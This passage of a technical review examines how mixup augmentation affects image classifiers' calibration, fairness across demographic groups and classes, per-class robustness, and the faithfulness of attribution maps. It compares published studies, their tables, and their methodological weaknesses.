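| CIFAR-10, shared weights | 1.8 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100, shared weights | 2.8 | 9.7 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet, shared weights | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, independent | 0.8 | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100, independent | 2.1 | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, shared weights | 12.9 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100, shared weights | 19.1 | 8.8 | 8.9 |

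Mixup made the CIFAR ensembles more accurate but also underconfident, which at least tripled their ECE on the normal test images. The individual mixup networks were already underconfident, and averaging their predictions added to the problem. Strong label smoothing harmed ensembles in the same way. On corrupted images, where ordinary ensembles were overconfident, mixup's lower confidence helped.

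CAMixup turns mixup on or off for each class. After each pass through the training data, it compares confidence with accuracy for every class on held-out images. In the next pass, it mixes only examples from classes on which the network isn't underconfident. On CIFAR-10, it applied mixup to the cat and dog classes in more than 80% of the passes, but to cars and ships in fewer than 10%. The ensembles with shared weights kept nearly all of mixup's accuracy and became better calibrated than ordinary ensembles. For independently trained networks, CAMixup only partly corrected the calibration, and ECE stayed more than twice as high as without mixup.

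Temperature scaling, which Rahaman and Thiery proposed for mixup ensembles in 2020, is a simpler fix. In the example with three networks, applying a temperature of about 0.56 to the averaged prediction cuts the ECE from 10.8% to 0.8%. Wen and colleagues found that scaling also improved CAMixup ensembles on normal test images, but not on corrupted ones.

### Mixing similar pairs more strongly

Defenders of mixup reply that the damage comes from mixing pairs carelessly. Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, argue that a blend of two very different images is more likely to have a wrong label, a broader version of the manifold intrusion problem. In their tests on CIFAR, mixing only pairs that were closer than the median gave better calibration than mixing only the more distant ones. But leaving out too many pairs reduced accuracy, so their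 method keeps every pair and adjusts how strongly it mixes:

1. Pair the images in a batch at random, as in mixup.
2. Compute the squared distance between the embeddings of each pair and divide it by the batch average. Call the result $d$.
3. Compute $\tau = \tau_{\max}\exp\!\big(-(d-1)/(2\tau_{\text{std}}^2)\big)$.
4. Draw the mixing weight from a Beta($\tau$, $\tau$) distribution, and mix the images and labels as usual.

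With the default settings, $\tau_{\max} = 1$ and $\tau_{\text{std}} = 0.25$, a pair at the average distance has $\tau = 1$. If $d = 0.8$, $\tau$ is about 5 and the image with the larger weight makes up 62% of the blend on average. If $d = 1.2$, $\tau$ is 0.2 and that image makes up 90% on average.

Bouniot and colleagues compared the methods on a ResNet-101, again before and after temperature scaling. The figures are ECE in percent.

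| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3 → 0.58 | 14.3 → 1.82 | 4.0 → 1.62 |
| Mixup | 2.2 → 1.47 | 5.8 → 2.58 | 5.5 → 1.93 |
| MIT | 2.3 → 0.93 | 9.6 → 2.39 | 7.9 → 1.52 |
| Similarity-based mixup | 2.2 → 0.47 | 2.2 → 1.11 | 3.0 → 1.06 |

Plain mixup was worse calibrated than ordinary training after scaling on all three datasets, which confirms the 2023 finding. MIT did better than mixup but beat ordinary training only on Tiny ImageNet, a less favorable result than its inventors reported. Similarity-based mixup had the lowest ECE of the four after scaling on every dataset, with about the same accuracy as plain mixup. This result is the best evidence that a form of mixup can improve calibration beyond what temperature scaling does alone.

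It's less clear that avoiding mislabeled blends is the reason. Images of the same class tend to have similar embeddings, and their blends keep a hard label however strongly the method mixes them. Suppose late in training all images of a class have the same embedding, and ten equally common classes lie equally far apart. One pair in ten then has a distance of zero, and every other pair has $d = 1/0.9 = 1.11$, for which the formula gives $\tau = 0.41$. Images of different classes would mix about as they do in plain mixup with α = 0.4, which is in the range that gave the best calibration in 2019.

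In a separate test with a ResNet-34 and no temperature scaling, plain mixup with α = 0.1 was almost as well calibrated as the similarity-based method. Its ECE was 2.0% compared with 1.8% on CIFAR-10, and 3.1% compared with 2.7% on CIFAR-100, differences no larger than the variation between runs. The similarity-based method was more accurate by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 points on CIFAR-100, so its advantage over light mixing may lie mostly in accuracy.

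### Adding a penalty on the gradient

Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, leave the mixing as it is and change the loss. Distributionally robust optimization trains a model for the worst dataset within a certain distance of the real one. That is hard to compute exactly, so they use an approximation. For each batch, the method mixes the images and labels, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each blended input, and minimizes

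$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i + \rho\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert\nabla_x \ell_i\rVert^q\Big)^{1/q}.$$

The first term is the usual mixup loss. The second term grows with the size of the gradients. Its strength is set by $\rho$, and $q$ determines how much weight the largest gradients get. The table gives the ECE in percent for an 18-layer residual network.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Mixup, α = 0.2 | With penalty | Mixup, α = 1 | With penalty |
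|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 14.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 15.0 | 8.3 |

The penalty cut the ECE by roughly half or more, and accuracy rose slightly. But Hu and colleagues used uncorrected confidences and didn't test temperature scaling, so their results don't show whether fitting a single temperature would work as well. At α = 1 on CIFAR-10, even the network with the penalty was worse calibrated than the ordinary one. With α = 0.2, the penalty also raised the ECE on corrupted images from both datasets.

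As the penalty was made 50 times stronger, the ECE on CIFAR-10 stayed between 5.8% and 7.5% with no clear trend. If the penalty were responsible for the improvement, the ECE would probably have changed more, so some other difference between the training runs may have contributed. Each result also comes from a single run, and the paper's theorem is about the loss on shifted data, not calibration.

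### When there are no data for correction

In tests by Wang and colleagues, fitting a temperature on held-out data improved calibration more than mixup did. Ordinary training with temperature scaling had a lower average ECE on every dataset than mixup without scaling, even at mixup's best α (0.73% against 2.5% on CIFAR-10, for example). Fitting a temperature is therefore worthwhile whenever some labeled examples can be spared, whether or not mixup is also used for its accuracy.

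Some datasets are too small to spare held-out examples. With 32 labeled film reviews, as in the smallest BERT experiments, a held-out set would use up much of the training data. Light mixing is a reasonable default in such cases. With α = 0.1 and no correction, mixup had a lower ECE than ordinary training in 14 of the 16 comparisons by Wang and colleagues, with average gains ranging from almost nothing on SVHN to 12 points on Tiny ImageNet. With α = 1, it had a lower ECE in only seven of the 16. Similarity-based mixup is a good alternative for images, because the same default setting worked on all the datasets its inventors tried. CAMixup and MIT are unsuitable here because both need held-out images. Based on the bird and car results, mixup may be riskier for networks already trained on a large dataset, which may have little overconfidence to remove.

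Held-out data may also differ from the data the model is used on. A hospital may have labeled scans from its old machine but none from the new one, and a temperature fitted to the old scans may not suit the new ones. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, without any correction, Bouniot and colleagues measured an ECE of 21.8% for ordinary training, 14.3% for mixup and 6.9% for their similarity-based version. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the figures were 32.0%, 17.7% and 9.9%. A temperature fitted to undamaged images might narrow these gaps, as it did in tests by Pinto and colleagues.

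## Does mixup make models fairer across groups and classes?

Most of the evidence that mixup makes models fairer comes from Fair Mixup, which adds a fairness penalty to plain mixup. In a large comparison on US census data, plain mixup usually helped a little and Fair Mixup usually did harm, but the comparison used a measure that Fair Mixup wasn't designed to improve. Plain mixup raises average accuracy across classes but makes the model worse at recognizing some of them.

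### How Fair Mixup works

Chuang and Mroueh aim to reduce the demographic parity gap, the difference between a model's average scores for two groups. Adding this gap to the training loss, which they call gap regularization, can close it on the training examples while the model still treats new people unequally. Fair Mixup therefore also controls how the model behaves on interpolations between the two groups.

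Draw a person $x_0$ from group 0 and a person $x_1$ from group 1, and move in a straight line from one to the other:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

Let $\mu(t)$ be the model's average score at step $t$ over all such pairs. At $t = 0$ this is the average score of group 0, and at $t = 1$ it is the average score of group 1. The gap is therefore the total change along the path, which is the integral of the rate of change:

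$$\Delta\mathrm{DP} = |\mu(1)-\mu(0)| = \left|\int_0^1 \mu'(t)\,dt\right| \;\leq\; \int_0^1 |\mu'(t)|\,dt$$

The last integral is the total distance the average score travels, up and down. Chuang and Mroueh describe it as the arc length of the path. Suppose the average score rises from 0.30 to 0.60 and then falls to 0.35. The gap is 0.05, but the distance is 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. The distance is never smaller than the gap, so keeping the distance short also keeps the gap small.

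Because the mixing is linear, the chain rule gives the rate of change directly, and the penalty becomes

$$R = \int_0^1 \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x_t)^{\top}(x_1-x_0)\big]\Big|\,dt.$$

Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus a constant times $R$. In practice, each batch uses a single random value of $t$ instead of computing the whole integral. For equalized odds, the method computes one penalty among people whose true answer is yes and another among those whose true answer is no. Another version mixes hidden features, as manifold mixup does.

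Fair Mixup blends inputs only for its penalty. Its classification loss uses unmixed examples with hard labels, so it lacks the soft labels that cause much of plain mixup's effect on confidence. The penalty takes the average before the absolute value, so a rising score for some pairs can cancel a falling score for others. It therefore constrains the groups' averages and doesn't guarantee that the model treats similar individuals alike. If the score is a linear function of the input, the average changes at a constant rate between the groups and $R$ equals the gap exactly, so Fair Mixup can improve on gap regularization only when the model is nonlinear.

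*AFed* (2025) carries the idea of a path between groups into federated learning, where several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data.

### The 2021 experiments

Chuang and Mroueh tested the method on three datasets:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, over 40,000 people from the 1994 US census | Income above $50,000 | Men and women |
| CelebA, over 200,000 celebrity photographs | "Attractive", smiling or wavy hair, as three separate tasks | Men and women |
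| Toxicity, 22,835 online comments | Whether the comment is toxic | Comments that mention Black people and comments that mention Asian people |

The Fair Mixup paper compared its method with ordinary training, gap regularization and adversarial debiasing. In adversarial debiasing, a second network is trained to predict a person's group from the classifier's predictions, and the classifier is trained to prevent this. The paper varied the strength of each fairness term and plotted the remaining gap against average precision, which measures how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones.

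For demographic parity, Fair Mixup gave the best tradeoff on all three datasets. It also did best for equalized odds, though on Adult it was only slightly ahead of gap regularization. Mixing hidden features improved the CelebA results further. On Adult, gap regularization did better on the training set, and Fair Mixup was ahead only on new people. This supports the claim that controlling the path helps fairness carry over from the training data.

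None of the baselines was plain mixup, so these experiments don't show that blending without the penalty makes a model fairer.

### Thirteen methods and up to 81 groups

Halevy, Hou and Badrinath made the missing comparison in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All*. They used recent census data from the ten most populous US states in four years. For each state and year, they predicted whether a person had a job and whether their income was above the state's median, giving 80 tasks in total. The groups were disabled people, racial groups and the disabled members of each racial group. There were up to 81 groups, and as many as 55 of them each made up no more than 0.25% of the people in their dataset.

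The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on the yes cases and on the no cases. They also measured the multicalibration violation by sorting each group's predictions into intervals by score and finding the largest difference between the average score and the true rate in any interval. The summary score below averages the percentage rise in balanced accuracy and the percentage fall in the worst group's violation, both relative to ordinary training. Positive numbers are improvements. The Fair Mixup columns show the version that penalizes the demographic parity gap.

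| Groups considered | Employment, plain mixup | Employment, Fair Mixup | Income, plain mixup | Income, Fair Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.9 | −3.4 | 1.2 | −3.3 |
| Larger racial groups and disabled people | 3.1 | −2.2 | 1.3 | −3.4 |
| Smallest racial groups and disabled people | 2.6 | −5.2 | 3.1 | −10.8 |
| Disabled people only | −23.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | −10.1 |
| Rarest racial group and disabled people | 2.0 | −5.3 | 1.6 | −7.7 |

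Plain mixup did better than ordinary training in nine of the ten settings. The study also tested four versions of Fair Mixup in all ten settings, and 36 of these 40 results were worse than ordinary training.

The gains from plain mixup are small and less certain than they appear in the table. In six of the ten settings, plain mixup's summary score doesn't match the violations that the paper also lists. For disabled people and the employment task, for example, the violation is 0.121 both with and without mixup, which doesn't fit a score of −23.2. In the four settings where the figures agree, plain mixup reduced the worst violation by about 4% to 9%. With all groups and the employment task, the worst violation fell from 0.674 to 0.628, while balanced accuracy fell from 82.4% to 81.6%.

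Violations as large as 0.67 are likely when groups are very small. The smallest group had about 30 members on average, before the data were divided into training and test sets. If one member has a job but a score of 0.3, and no one else in the group has a score in the same interval, the violation is already 0.7. The worst-group figure therefore partly reflects chance, though averaging ten runs on each of 40 datasets reduced this problem.

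Correcting the scores after training worked better than mixup when there were many groups. This method sets aside a quarter of the training data and learns an adjustment for each group and score interval. With all groups, its results were 8.3 on employment and 9.9 on income. Adding plain mixup raised these figures to 10.4 and 11.6, and the combination was the best of the 13 methods in six of the ten settings.

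### Balancing, blending and the penalty

Fair Mixup differs from ordinary training in three ways. It fills each batch with equal numbers of people from inside and outside a group, it blends them, and it penalizes unequal treatment. Halevy and colleagues built intermediate methods that have only some of these features. Two methods that differ in a single feature then show roughly what it contributes:

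| Change | What it isolates | Settings where the score improved |
|---|---|---|
| From ordinary training to balanced batches | Balancing | 1 of 10 |
| From ordinary training to plain mixup | Blending, without balancing | 9 of 10 |
| From balanced batches to balanced batches with blending | Blending, with balancing | 3 of 10 |
| From balanced blending with the ordinary loss to Fair Mixup, in three versions | Penalty | 13 of 30 |

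Balancing did the most consistent harm. Halevy and colleagues suggest this is because a batch limited by the size of a small group contains too few people from the majority. Balanced training also ran more steps, because it went through the groups one by one, but the extra steps can't fully explain the harm. When disabled people were the only group, the number of steps was the same, and balancing still lowered the income score by 12.3.

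They conclude that blending is the useful part of Fair Mixup. That holds for blending random pairs, but adding blends to balanced batches made the score worse in seven of ten settings. They acknowledge that the effect of the penalty was inconsistent.

Changing the mix of groups may still help despite the harm from balancing, since exact balance may be the wrong target. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) points out that adding artificial examples shifts the model's decision boundary, and that the amounts that best reduce a disparity need not make the groups equal in size.

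Fair Mixup may have been at a disadvantage in the study because Chuang and Mroueh designed it for one pair of groups at a time, not for dozens of overlapping ones. The results partly support this explanation. When disabled people were the only group, all four versions of Fair Mixup beat ordinary training on employment by 0.6 to 3.8, but did worse on income by 10 to 12. Even on employment, Fair Mixup's penalty doesn't explain the gain, because balanced blending with the ordinary loss scored 4.5, more than any version of Fair Mixup.

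### How the two measures can disagree

A model can pass the fairness test in one of these papers and fail the test in the other. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B have a job, and the model knows nothing about a person except their group. It can report each group's true rate, or it can give everyone the same score:

| | Score, group A | Score, group B | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Multicalibration violation |
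|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Same score for all | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The second model is perfectly fair by both of Chuang and Mroueh's measures, and the first is not. Multicalibration gives the opposite result. A strong Fair Mixup penalty pushes a model like the first toward the second.

Better training can't remove this conflict when the groups' true rates differ. In the Toxicity data, 18.8% of the comments mentioning Black people and 6.4% of those mentioning Asian people are labeled toxic. A model that closes the demographic parity gap must predict the same average rate for both groups, so its average will be off by at least 6.2 percentage points, half the difference, for at least one of them.

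The 2021 experiments never tested multicalibration, so Halevy and colleagues' results don't refute them. But the choice of measure explains only part of Fair Mixup's poor results. Two of the four versions penalized differences between groups in prediction error instead of scores, and one of these did so within each score interval, much as multicalibration does. Both were worse than ordinary training in nine of ten settings, like the original versions.

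Equal average scores can also hide unequal decisions. In an example from Chuang and Mroueh's appendix, 60% of one group get a score of 1 and the rest get 0, while everyone in the other group gets 0.6. Both averages are 0.6, so the demographic parity gap is zero. But if a lender approves everyone with a score above 0.5, it approves 60% of the first group and all of the second. Chuang and Mroueh therefore repeated the Adult test at nine decision thresholds and averaged the gaps. Fair Mixup still gave the best tradeoff for demographic parity, and it performed about as well as gap regularization for equalized odds.

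### Photographs and medical images

The 2026 evidence on images is also mixed. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared many fairness methods with carefully tuned ordinary training. Its version of mixup blends images from different groups but adds no fairness penalty, so it lies between plain mixup and Fair Mixup. In the next table, a parity score of 100 means perfect equality, and the accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between groups. Each cell lists the result for ordinary training first, then for mixup. For the two medical datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k, the last two columns use AUC, the probability that a malignant case gets a higher score than a benign one.

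| Dataset and groups | Equalized odds | Demographic parity | Accuracy gap | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | 81.9 → 87.1 | 67.2 → 70.8 | 6.8 → 6.9 | 86.6 → 85.6 |
| UTKFace, race | 97.6 → 97.6 | 94.6 → 94.5 | 2.3 → 2.5 | 92.8 → 92.6 |
| FairFace, gender | 96.2 → 96.6 | 97.6 → 97.6 | 0.9 → 1.9 | 66.8 → 65.4 |
| Facet, gender | 96.5 → 97.5 | 95.4 → 96.7 | 4.3 → 4.3 | 67.6 → 67.9 |
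| HAM10000 skin images, age | 86.8 → 91.1 | 81.5 → 88.5 | 4.1 → 4.1 | 88.4 → 86.5 |
| Fitz17k skin images, skin type | 94.9 → 96.2 | 94.5 → 94.5 | 2.9 → 2.4 | 89.7 → 90.6 |
| Waterbirds, background | 66.5 → 81.4 | 77.7 → 86.0 | 2.9 → 3.4 | 85.6 → 87.7 |

Mixup improved equalized odds on six of the seven datasets, by up to 15 points. It clearly improved demographic parity on four and barely changed it on the others. But the gap between the groups' accuracies narrowed only on Fitz17k, and it grew by a full point on FairFace.

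Parity scores can rise without anyone being better off. A model that gives everyone the same answer scores 100 on both parity scores. On HAM10000, mixup improved both, yet the AUC for the worse-served age group fell from 84.7 to 82.3. Tan and colleagues also counted the test sets on which each method improved results for both groups. Mixup did so on three of the seven, while RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations and color shifts to single images, did so on all seven.

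The largest parity gain was on Waterbirds, which has no groups of people. Tan and colleagues warn that many methods do well on Waterbirds but not on datasets with demographic groups, so success on it can make fairness look easier than it is. Plain mixup had inconsistent effects on worst-group accuracy under distribution shift, including a drop on Waterbirds.

*Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari, 2026) shows how a gap can narrow for the wrong reason. It used Fair Mixup as one of its baselines for recognizing 15 labels, from hernia to "no finding", on 112,120 chest X-rays. The figures are medians over the 15 labels.

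| Training | Worst age group, AUC | Gap between age groups | Worst sex, AUC | Gap between sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.731 | 0.052 | 0.760 | 0.031 |
| Balanced sampling | 0.737 | 0.049 | 0.749 | 0.030 |
| Fair Mixup | 0.609 | 0.026 | 0.628 | 0.036 |
| Fair Mixup on hidden features | 0.638 | 0.043 | 0.711 | 0.031 |

Fair Mixup halved the gap between patients under 60 and older ones, but it did so by making diagnosis much less accurate for both. For the worse-served age group, AUC fell from 0.731 to 0.609. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing. The gap between men and women didn't narrow. Solomon and colleagues trained the Fair Mixup models for 50 epochs and the ordinary model for 100, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the shorter training.

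### Classes that lose accuracy

Mixup can also affect classes unequally, even when the data contain no groups of people. Lee, Lee and Kim (2023), in *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation Are Class Dependent*, compared each class's recall (the share of its images classified correctly) with and without mixing. They tested plain mixup, CutMix and Puzzle Mix, and averaged each result over at least five networks.

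| Data and network | Method | Accuracy | Classes with lower recall | Average loss in those classes, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small wide network | None | 74.4% | – | – |
| | Mixup | 75.2% | 32 of 100 | 4.0 |
| | CutMix | 75.4% | 21 of 100 | 7.4 |
| | Puzzle Mix | 76.9% | 11 of 100 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 50-layer network | None | 78.9% | – | – |
| | Mixup | 80.4% | 24 of 100 | 2.2 |
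| | CutMix | 81.9% | 13 of 100 | 0.8 |
| | Puzzle Mix | 82.9% | 6 of 100 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | None | 76.9% | – | – |
| | Mixup | 77.8% | 332 of 1,000 | 2.2 |
| | CutMix | 78.5% | 225 of 1,000 | 2.0 |

With the 50-layer network, mixup raised recall for beetles by 7.3 points and lowered it for dolphins by 6.7. Plain mixup harmed the most classes in every comparison, but CutMix could lower recall more in the classes it harmed. The spread of the losses in the small network implies that at least one class lost more than 17 points under CutMix and at least one lost more than 9 under mixup. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, mixup lowered recall for one class by 1.4 points, and CutMix didn't lower it for any.

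The number of harmed classes probably overstates the problem, because each ImageNet class has only 50 test images and results vary between training runs. If mixup helped every class by 0.9 points, and chance typically moved each measured change by 2 points, about a third of the classes would still appear to get worse, which is roughly the share in the table. On CIFAR-100, Lee and colleagues found that some classes varied widely from run to run, and they accept that mixup isn't the only cause of the differences. Losses of seven points or more, averaged over five networks, are much harder to attribute to chance.

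Two further results suggest that the larger losses are real. Lee and colleagues showed blends of increasing strength to a network trained without mixup. In most cases, the network's evidence for the original class faded faster for classes that mixup harms than for classes it helps. A blend that is 70% lamp may still look 70% like a lamp, while one that is 70% dolphin may look much less than 70% like a dolphin, so mixup's labels are less accurate for some classes than for others. Mixup also lowered the small network's average confidence more in the harmed classes (by 0.24) than in the others (by 0.20), and the classes that lost the most recall also lost a lot of confidence.

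How well the ordinary network recognized a class did not predict whether mixup would harm it. The harmed classes included both easy and difficult ones, so a user has to check recall for each class.

Their remedy, DropMix, leaves a random share of the training images unmixed, with hard labels. In the small network, leaving 40% unmixed reduced the number of harmed classes from 32 to 21 and their average drop from 4.0 to 1.6 points, and accuracy rose to 76.0%. On ImageNet, leaving 10% unmixed helped much less, reducing the number of harmed classes from 332 to 316 for mixup and from 225 to 187 for CutMix. Lowering α instead gave a smaller gain in accuracy in the small network and didn't clearly reduce the number of harmed classes. RegMixup, which did well under distribution shift, also trains on both mixed and unmixed images.

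### Mixing within a class to even out robustness

*Interpretable self-supervised transformers for resting-state EEG analysis in Alzheimer's disease* mixes only examples of the same class, because a blend of recordings from a healthy brain and a diseased one may not resemble a recording from any real brain. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Learning Fair Robustness via Domain Mixup*, also mix only examples of the same class, to make a model equally robust on all classes.

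Adversarial training tends to protect some classes better than others. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network may make few errors on cars but many on cats, with or without an attack. Zhong and Tandon mix adversarial examples from the same class during this training, and analyze the effect for a linear classifier and two classes that form equally wide Gaussian clouds.

The average of two examples from one cloud has the same center but a smaller spread. Its variance shrinks by the factor

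$$g(\lambda) = \lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2,$$

which is one half for an even blend. The classes then overlap less, so the classifier relies less on which class is more common. The published theorem measures the mixup model's errors on blended inputs, but the conclusion also holds for unmixed ones. Suppose the classes are centered at 1 and −1 with a variance of 1, and the first makes up 80% of the data:

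| Training | Decision threshold | Error, common class | Error, rare class | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmixed examples | −0.69 | 4.5% | 37.9% | 11.2% |
| Even blends within each class | −0.35 | 8.9% | 25.7% | 12.3% |

Mixing halves the difference between the classes. It lowers the error on the rare class, raises it on the common class, and slightly raises the overall error. The same reasoning applies under attack, which in effect moves the two centers closer together.

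However, the classes in CIFAR-10 are equally common, and for two such classes with equal spread the theory predicts no difference to remove. It therefore doesn't explain the results of the CIFAR-10 experiment, in which Zhong and Tandon trained a 20-layer network and attacked it with FGSM:

| Size of attack | Adversarial training | Average error | Error, worst class | Gap between best and worst class |
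|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Without mixing | 4.7% | 12.4% | 11.1 points |
| 0.1 | With mixing | 4.8% | 8.9% | 7.0 points |
| 0.3 | Without mixing | 7.0% | 12.7% | 11.0 points |
| 0.3 | With mixing | 1.1% | 3.8% | 3.8 points |

Mixing within classes narrowed the gap at both attack sizes, but the error rates cast doubt on the test. With mixing, the average error fell from 4.8% to 1.1% when the attack became three times as large. An attacker allowed to make larger changes can still make small ones, so the true worst-case error can't fall as the attack grows. The network has probably learned to resist the particular pattern that a single FGSM step produces. Plain mixup's gains against FGSM almost disappeared under iterative attacks, and the improvement in equality between classes could disappear too.

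## Does mixup improve gradient explanations?

There is little evidence that plain mixup improves gradient explanations, and some evidence that it makes them worse. Favorable reports on the attribution maps of mixup networks rely on visual inspection and include no maps from the same networks under ordinary training. The most thorough comparison found that maps from mixup networks put less weight on the object and were less faithful. The loss of faithfulness was large on CIFAR-10 but small on ImageNet, where it may result from how the test works.

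### Better boxes with CutMix

Papers on CutMix and similar variants often report that their networks locate objects better. Yun and colleagues measured this on ImageNet by turning each network's attribution map into a box and comparing it with a box drawn by a person. Localization accuracy was 46.3% with ordinary training, 47.3% with CutMix and 45.8% with plain mixup, so this result counts slightly against mixup.

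Yun and colleagues suggested that blended images confuse a network about which cues to use, and illustrated this with activation maps for a blend of two dogs. But they made the maps with a network that hadn't been trained on blends, to isolate the effect of the image, so the maps don't show the effect of such training.

Xu, Kao and Keuper (2025), in *Informed Mixing*, use attribution maps during training to find the area that the network currently relies on most. They cover that area with another image, so that the network has to learn from the rest. They call the method GradMix, but it is different from the GradMix used for learning classes in sequence. The paper shows a few photographs in which the resulting maps cover more of the object, but these examples don't test faithfulness. The method also pastes patches, whereas mixup averages whole images and labels.

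### Medical maps judged by eye

*Demystifying Deep Learning Decisions in Leukemia Diagnostics Using Explainable AI* (Altalhi and Alzahrani, 2026) makes the strongest claim for plain mixup, that it gave the most faithful and stable explanations. Altalhi and Alzahrani trained seven kinds of network to recognize types of leukemia in microscope images, using mixup with α = 0.2, CutMix, AugMix or RandAugment. They then made explanation maps with Grad-CAM and with LIME, which hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output.

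The researchers used "faithful" to mean that the maps looked medically sensible. They checked whether the highlighted areas fell on the nuclei of leukemic cells, where a pathologist would look, but gave no numerical score and left quantitative tests of faithfulness to future work. They had also cropped the images to the cell before training, so there was less background for any map to highlight.

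Their comparison can't isolate the effect of mixup either. Every network was trained with one of the four augmentations, and the paper shows Grad-CAM maps only for mixup and AugMix, which had looked best under LIME. The mixup networks were also usually the most accurate. Some of the worst maps came from a ResNet-50 trained with RandAugment to tell leukemic cells from healthy ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 40%, compared with 73% for the same network trained with mixup. A network that performs this poorly is unlikely to produce sensible maps.

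Visual judgments can also be inconsistent. The results section lists MobileNetV2 as one of the two networks with the best maps, but the conclusion describes its Grad-CAM maps as mixed.

Ayhan, Neubauer and colleagues (2024) combined mixup with guided backpropagation in *Interpretable detection of epiretinal membrane from optical coherence tomography*. They trained an ensemble of five networks to find thin membranes on the surface of the retina, using 11,061 scans. The guided backpropagation maps clearly marked the membranes, including small ones that are hard for doctors to see, and mostly left other changes in the retina unmarked.

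Removing both mixup and ensembling raised the calibration error from 0.02 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy. The researchers didn't compare maps with and without these methods, so mixup's effect on the maps is unknown. In one scan, the map highlighted the membrane but the ensemble still gave the wrong answer. Guided backpropagation tends to bring out lines and edges, and these membranes appear as thin bright lines, so a convincing map is weak evidence about how the network reached its decision.

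### How much attribution falls on the object

In *Analyzing Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Model Interpretability*, Won, Bae and Kim (2023) compared mixup and four other mixing methods with ordinary training. They used Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and IBA (Information Bottlenecks for Attribution), which adds noise to a layer's features to find which parts of the image the prediction depends on.

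The ImageNet experiments used published ResNet-50 networks and 2,000 test images. The networks had classified these images correctly with confidence above 0.6, and the box around the object covered 10% to 50% of each image.

Won and colleagues argue that the usual box-overlap test is misleading. It keeps every pixel whose attribution is above a threshold, draws the smallest box around those pixels and measures its overlap with the hand-drawn box. The test ignores how attribution varies above the threshold, so a map that is strongest on the object can produce the same box as one that is strongest just beside it. The result also depends on the threshold, and broad maps have an advantage.

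In a howler monkey example from the first version of the paper, 90% of the attribution lay inside the hand-drawn box with ordinary training, compared with 72% to 80% with mixup, CutMix and two related methods. Yet the overlap score was higher with these four methods, at 0.54 to 0.86 compared with 0.47, because their broader maps produced boxes closer to the size of the monkey.

The researchers therefore measured the share of total attribution inside the hand-drawn box. A map that highlighted every pixel equally would score between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on the size of the box.

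| Attribution method, ImageNet | Share in box, ordinary | Share in box, mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.549 | 0.530 |
| IBA | 0.637 | 0.608 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.494 | 0.485 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.465 | 0.420 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.651 | 0.403 |
| Average of all five | 0.559 | 0.489 |
| Average without guided backpropagation | 0.536 | 0.511 |

Mixup lowered the share for every method, but guided backpropagation accounts for about 70% of the average drop. Its maps aren't true gradients of the model, so the average overstates the effect on gradient explanations. It is also harder to credit mixup for the retinal maps, because they came from guided backpropagation, the method mixup harmed most on ImageNet. But the ImageNet network used heavier mixing, with α = 1 rather than the 0.4 or less used for the retinal scans.

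A second measure divides the attribution inside the box by the number of pixels above a threshold, and combines the results over many thresholds. Its average fell only from 0.326 to 0.308 with mixup. One score in the mixup average, 0.272 for Integrated Gradients, looks like a copying error, because it is the same as the SmoothGrad score next to it, while the other networks in that comparison score between 0.163 and 0.187. If the true value is in that range, mixup's average is below 0.3.

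Both measures test agreement with human expectations rather than faithfulness, so a lower share doesn't by itself mean that the map is wrong.

Won and colleagues therefore also used artificial images in which an object, such as a dog, was pasted into a random scene, such as a bamboo forest. One network learned to name the object and another to name the scene, so only one of the two was the right answer for each network. The scene network's maps should mostly avoid the object, but with mixup they focused strongly on it even when the network named the scene correctly. This is a good design for testing faithfulness, but the paper shows only example maps and gives no score.

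### Deleting the least important patches

Won and colleagues' main test of faithfulness, Inter-Model Deletion, works as follows:

1. Divide the image into small patches, 7 by 7 pixels on ImageNet and 2 by 2 on CIFAR-10, and rank them by average attribution.
2. Replace the patches one after another with a constant color, starting with the least important, and record the network's output. If the map is faithful, the output should stay high for a long time.
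3. Do the same in five random orders.
4. Subtract the random curve from the ranked one and compute the area between them.

If $x^{\text{ranked}}_t$ and $x^{\text{random}}_t$ are the images after a share $t$ of the patches has gone, the score is

$$\int_0^1 \big[f(x^{\text{ranked}}_t) - f(x^{\text{random}}_t)\big]\,dt,$$

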